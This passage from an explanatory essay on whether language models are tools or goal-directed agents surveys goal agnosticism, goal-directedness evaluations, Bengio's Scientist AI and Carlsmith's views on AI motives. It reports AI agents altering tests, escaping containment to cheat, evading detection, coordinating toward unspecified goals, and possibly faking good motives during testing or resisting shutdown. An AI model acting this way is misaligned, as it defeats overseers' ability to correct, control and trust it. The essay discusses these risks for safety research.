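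The requirement about preferences is not enough by itself. The *FAQ* describes a hypothetical machine that does nothing when its switch is to the left and tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can when the switch is to the right. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because its preferences depend on the switch. But half of its settings are disastrous, so it fails the requirement about random sampling. A language model's prompt is more like a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, of which perhaps one is that bad.

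The difficulty is that people choose prompts for a purpose, not at random, and somebody who wants an agent will look for a prompt that produces one. The *FAQ* concedes that its definition sets no minimum on how hard it must be to specify a dangerous agent. Goal agnosticism does offer a safer default, because somebody has to make the system do harm, whereas a powerful optimiser with a badly chosen goal does harm as soon as it runs. But it does not prevent misuse. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse.

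Another commenter pointed out that a system without goals also has no reason to be careful. It might be brilliant at inventing microscopic machines but only moderately good at noticing what could go wrong, and it might cause an irreversible accident because it didn't check as carefully as it could have. porby agreed that this could happen and counted it as accidental misuse by the people in charge, though classifying it that way doesn't make it less likely.

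The definition is also about behaviour, which limits what tests can establish. A commenter asked how we could tell a goal-agnostic system from one that only wants to appear goal-agnostic. porby answered that a system which behaves the right way in all circumstances is goal-agnostic, however it manages this. This answer is consistent, but testers can observe a system in only some circumstances.

### From predictor to agent

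Companies turn base models into agents by several methods, and only some of them alter the model.

| Step | Does the model change? | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that describes an agent | No | The text the model continues |
| Training on human ratings | Yes | A tendency towards answers that raters like |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | Yes | A tendency towards whatever earned the reward |
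| A loop with memory and tools | No | Lasting instructions, and outputs that do things |

A prompt can be enough to produce something with a goal. If the text so far is the record of a chess game between two grandmasters, a good predictor will continue with strong moves. It is useful to describe the simulated player as wanting to win, but the network hasn't changed, and it will write a recipe if the next prompt begins with a list of ingredients. By the boundary argument, the model and prompt together can be goal-directed even though the model alone is not.

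The *FAQ* defends this distinction against the objection that it is worthless because a simulated grandmaster beats people at chess just as a real chess optimiser does. It argues that the two would differ in other ways. A machine with unlimited computing power that searched every possible action for the one least likely to lose might do terrible things to its opponent, while a predictor that imitates a champion would do roughly what champions do. This difference is real, but it depends on the model having learned from people who behave tolerably well.

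Training on human ratings changes the network itself. People compare answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. A common version of the method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original habits. If *p* is the probability that the original model gives to answer *y*, *r* is the answer's rating and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of *y* proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

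Suppose the shopkeeper asks whether £18 is a sensible price, and the original model criticises her price 80% of the time and praises it 20%. If raters score praise one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of praise by about 7.4, so the model praises her price 65% of the time. If they score it two points higher, the model praises it 93% of the time.

People disagree about whether the resulting model is a tool or an agent. The formula only reweights what the model would have written anyway, much as if every prompt began with "Here is an answer that people would like". On that reading, the model is still mostly a tool, with one condition built in. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI without goals of its own, gives a more worrying interpretation. It argues that training a model to please means training it to "care" about the consequences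 of its outputs, in the minimal sense that the consequences influence what it outputs.

Training has optimised the model's answers for approval, but that doesn't necessarily make the model an optimiser. It may have learned only a habit of praising prices. It would be a consequentialist about approval if it estimated what a particular customer wanted to hear and chose its words accordingly. Ratings alone can't show which is the case, because both kinds of model would score well.

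Reinforcement learning on task success goes further, because the reward depends on what a series of actions achieves. Training can correct a model 1,000 times as it predicts a 1,000-token passage, but if the model writes 1,000 tokens to repair a program and the reward is a pass or a fail, it gets only one bit of information at the end. Many different ways of thinking would earn the same pass. In the discussion of temptation that followed his proposal, porby called prediction a highly constraining target, unlike a sparse and distant reward. He compared natural selection, which produced creatures with wants of their own, to reinforcement learning with sparse rewards.

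A model trained this way on thousands of faulty programs will tend to notice failed attempts and try again, since giving up never passes the tests. It might also learn to alter the tests. Training stores either tendency in the weights, so it may show up under prompts that don't ask for it. This training is therefore the most likely of the four steps to violate the condition about unconditional preferences, though whether it does in a given model is an empirical question.

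The loop does not change the model's weights. A short program sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the record, and repeats. The model in the tiger essay offered its user such a program. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes these systems as having beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language, and argues that this makes them safer because people can read the goal instead of inferring it from a reward.

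If the shopkeeper edits the file to change "sell 200 lamps" to "sell no more lamps", a loop built around a base model should stop trying to sell lamps at its next step, because the file contained its goal. If the model has also been trained on task success, the system may have goals that aren't in the file.

### Measuring how hard a model tries

One way to find out how agent-like these models are is to give them a goal and see what they do. But a model that fails may be incapable and not unmotivated. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and scored it as

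goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two of four blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring should get it to 16.8 cm, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67.

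The blocks existed only in text. Each was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, the average of four by 0.4 cm, and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm. The models were told they could take any number of measurements.

In one task, the model had to find and stack the two tallest blocks. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, 20% of its actions went wrong at random and 20% of the replies it received included irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands. Everitt and colleagues also tested each ability separately, and used 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well a model would do if it used those abilities fully. They ran eight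 models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of what they could do. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and still built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Long conversations don't seem to explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell short of its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks.

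The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But the experiments used a single toy world and models from early 2025, and the researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The results therefore don't show that the agents of 2026 are equally half-hearted.

More importantly, the score concerns only the goal in the prompt. A perfectly goal-agnostic model could score 1 if its prompt called for a diligent worker, and a model with a strong goal of its own could score 0 because it was pursuing that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure goals models might have acquired in training.

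In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, ten times on each of 300 mazes drawn in text. The mazes came in five sizes and six wall densities. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was apparently responding to the route rather than to incidental features of the drawing.

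When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to want the key, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The tendency is very mild, but it is evidence against assuming that everything a language agent will pursue can be read from its written instructions.

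They also trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and these got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of effort. This figure is only suggestive, because an inaccurate reconstruction will also make some wrong moves look right by chance.

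The model's next ten moves could also be partly decoded. Before the model began to reason in words, a decoder got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the model had reasoned, the decoder was better at predicting the next move (66% instead of 42%) but worse at sequences of five or more. The model seems to hold a rough plan and then concentrate on the next step. The researchers didn't show that the information the decoder read causes the model's behaviour. Altering the activity in single layers had no effect, and the behaviour changed only when they altered all the layers together.

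### Keeping capable systems tool-like

If each added step makes a model more like an agent, developers could skip some of those steps. Drexler's 2019 proposal for comprehensive AI services would divide the work among many systems, each with a limited task, a budget and an end point. Even the work of improving AI would be divided into such tasks. Some services would design and test others, and no single agent would rewrite itself.

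For the shop, this might mean one service that forecasts sales, another that writes advertisements and a third that orders stock. The shopkeeper reads each result and decides what to request next. A single call to a language model is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, since it takes in text, returns text and stops. But Drexler expected services to be narrow, and one model now forecasts sales, writes advertisements and does the accounts. This removes much of the protection that came from limiting each service to its own subject. It also makes the shopkeeper easy to replace with a loop that passes each result to the next call.

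*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general AI without goals, called Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its intended uses are to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents for danger, and assist research on building more capable AI safely. The paper argues that probabilistic predictions can be enough to design good experiments, without reinforcement learning.

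*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model trained to predict what people write will plausibly imitate their drives too. An ordinary language model may therefore not be a tool without goals. The paper proposes rewriting the training data for its own system, the Scientist AI. If a brochure contains the sentence "These lamps never overheat", an ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that the manufacturer made this claim, leaving the system to estimate whether the lamps overheat.

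The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose 90% of lamps like these are safe, and manufacturers claim safety for 99% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones. Bayes' rule then gives

P(safe | claim) = (0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.904

The brochure has hardly changed anything. A system that has learned this can predict with near certainty what the next brochure will claim, without adopting the claim.

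Training must also never depend on the effects of the system's answers. LawZero, which Bengio founded, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He can make his prediction come true by predicting defeat and playing badly. The Scientist AI's developers would score it only against a fixed set of data, so changing events would not improve its score. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, and a separate program would use those forecasts as a safety check. If someone asked whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, the system would estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm, and the program would withhold the answer if it was too risky.

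In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training loss, before any training has favoured some over others. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If *C* is instead a trillion, that upper limit is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

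Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. In a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires the predictor to underestimate the danger in 40 separate safety checks. If each error were an independent coin toss, only about one predictor in a trillion would make all 40. But the errors might not be independent, since one hidden goal or systematic blind spot could produce them all. They reply that such a pattern is still rare among predictors with the same loss, whatever causes it, and that training does not reward finding it. A critic would have to argue that, among equally accurate predictors, training favours the ones with goals, perhaps because planning is a compact way to predict well. This is worth taking seriously because researchers have found planning in chess and Sokoban networks, though that planning concerned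 only the game.

The theorem is conditional. The paper states what rewriting the data has to achieve but gives no finished method. It acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has slanted the data. There is not yet a trained Scientist AI to test at scale. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip-maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components.

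Goals can also return through the program that surrounds the predictor, because some forecasts make themselves true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails, but if the system predicts that the bank will survive, it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so choosing between them requires some other criterion, and the choice determines what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the outer program, under written rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places the problem in the outer program rather than the predictor, and looks for a way to break the tie that leaves nobody any discretion. Without such a method, whoever writes the rules supplies the goal.

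### The pressure to build agents

Even if a powerful tool is possible, people may not be content with one. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful, because they act without waiting for a person. They are also better at thinking, because the methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it to choose which data to study, how long to think, when to look something up and how to improve its own design, and a system forbidden to choose actions couldn't make these choices.

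It is easy to underestimate how long human approval takes. If a large shop reprices 2,000 products every hour and a manager takes 30 seconds to approve each price, approving one hour's prices takes nearly 17 hours. The shop can hire 17 managers, approve prices without reading them, or let the program set them without approval.

The *FAQ* gives a reason to doubt that competition will push people all the way to building strong optimisers. A strong optimiser with a badly specified goal tends to do something its owner didn't want, which makes it useless as a product as well as dangerous, so companies should prefer systems that infer what users mean over systems that maximise whatever users typed.

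A commenter tested this argument on a firm that uses AI to trade shares and wants the program to act alone, because people would slow it down. If the program profits from insider trading and hides it well, this harms everyone else in the market, and the firm has no reason to call the product useless. The firm may also overestimate its control over the program and find out too late. porby granted both possibilities, but expected many small, visible failures before any large one, and thought that these and legal liability would frighten companies into taking more care. Another reader told porby that his path to safe AI would not withstand human temptation if giving a goal-agnostic system goals is easy and brings great power.

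So far the industry has behaved much as Gwern predicted. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported Bengio's acknowledgement that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. By September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* was describing incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. Training on task success may help explain the cheating, since passing a test dishonestly earns the same reward as passing it honestly.

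Support for Gwern's claim about intelligence has been more mixed. Current models first gained their abilities by predicting text they did not choose, which is a kind of learning that involves very little agency. Reinforcement learning, tools and memory came later, which suggests that a system can acquire a great deal of knowledge without being an agent. This doesn't help the tool side much in practice, because a company that has trained a good predictor can add the remaining steps with a fraction of the effort, and its competitors are doing so.

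### Motives that need not be perfect

Carlsmith describes a position between building pure tools and trusting agents with the future, in an essay that is partly a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts much of their case. He agrees that training probably leaves AIs with strange, tangled motives, and that if a superintelligence pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, the future would contain almost nothing of value.

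But he denies that useful AIs need long-term goals that are safe to pursue that hard. He wants systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown. The motives that matter most for this concern actions rather than distant outcomes. They are more like an honest person's refusal to lie than a plan to maximise honesty in the world.

This makes mistakes less serious. If the shopkeeper's assistant cares only about lamp sales over the next fifty years, any flaw in that goal will do more harm as the assistant becomes more capable. If it helps with what she asks and won't deceive anyone, its reasons can be quite odd, as long as it refuses to deceive people in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which people can rely on for many purposes even though they make some errors that no person would.

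Such an assistant may pursue the sale of 200 lamps for weeks, work around obstacles, and count as an agent by any of the formal tests, so it is not a tool in the way a calculator is. But its goal comes from her instructions and ends when she withdraws them. In Carlsmith's terms, the assistant would have little ambition for power and strong inhibitions about how to get it.

He concedes that this leaves several familiar problems unsolved. An AI with both a long-term goal and inhibitions may look for the nearest plan that its inhibitions don't rule out. If the assistant is forbidden to file a false safety report about the rival, it might send the council true but trivial complaints every day until the rival gives up. An AI might also pretend to have the right motives during testing. And the inhibitions have to hold the first time that going rogue is a real option, in a situation that may be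 unlike any in training. Strange motives make this harder because people will have more trouble guessing how they apply to a new case.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the good behaviour of existing models has carried over well to new situations, and that their misbehaviour has mostly served recognisable goals, such as finishing the task. The cheating Bengio describes also served a recognisable goal, but an AI pursuing such a goal can still do a lot of damage. Carlsmith also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives to turn down chances to take power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he would want to stop relying on it as soon as possible.
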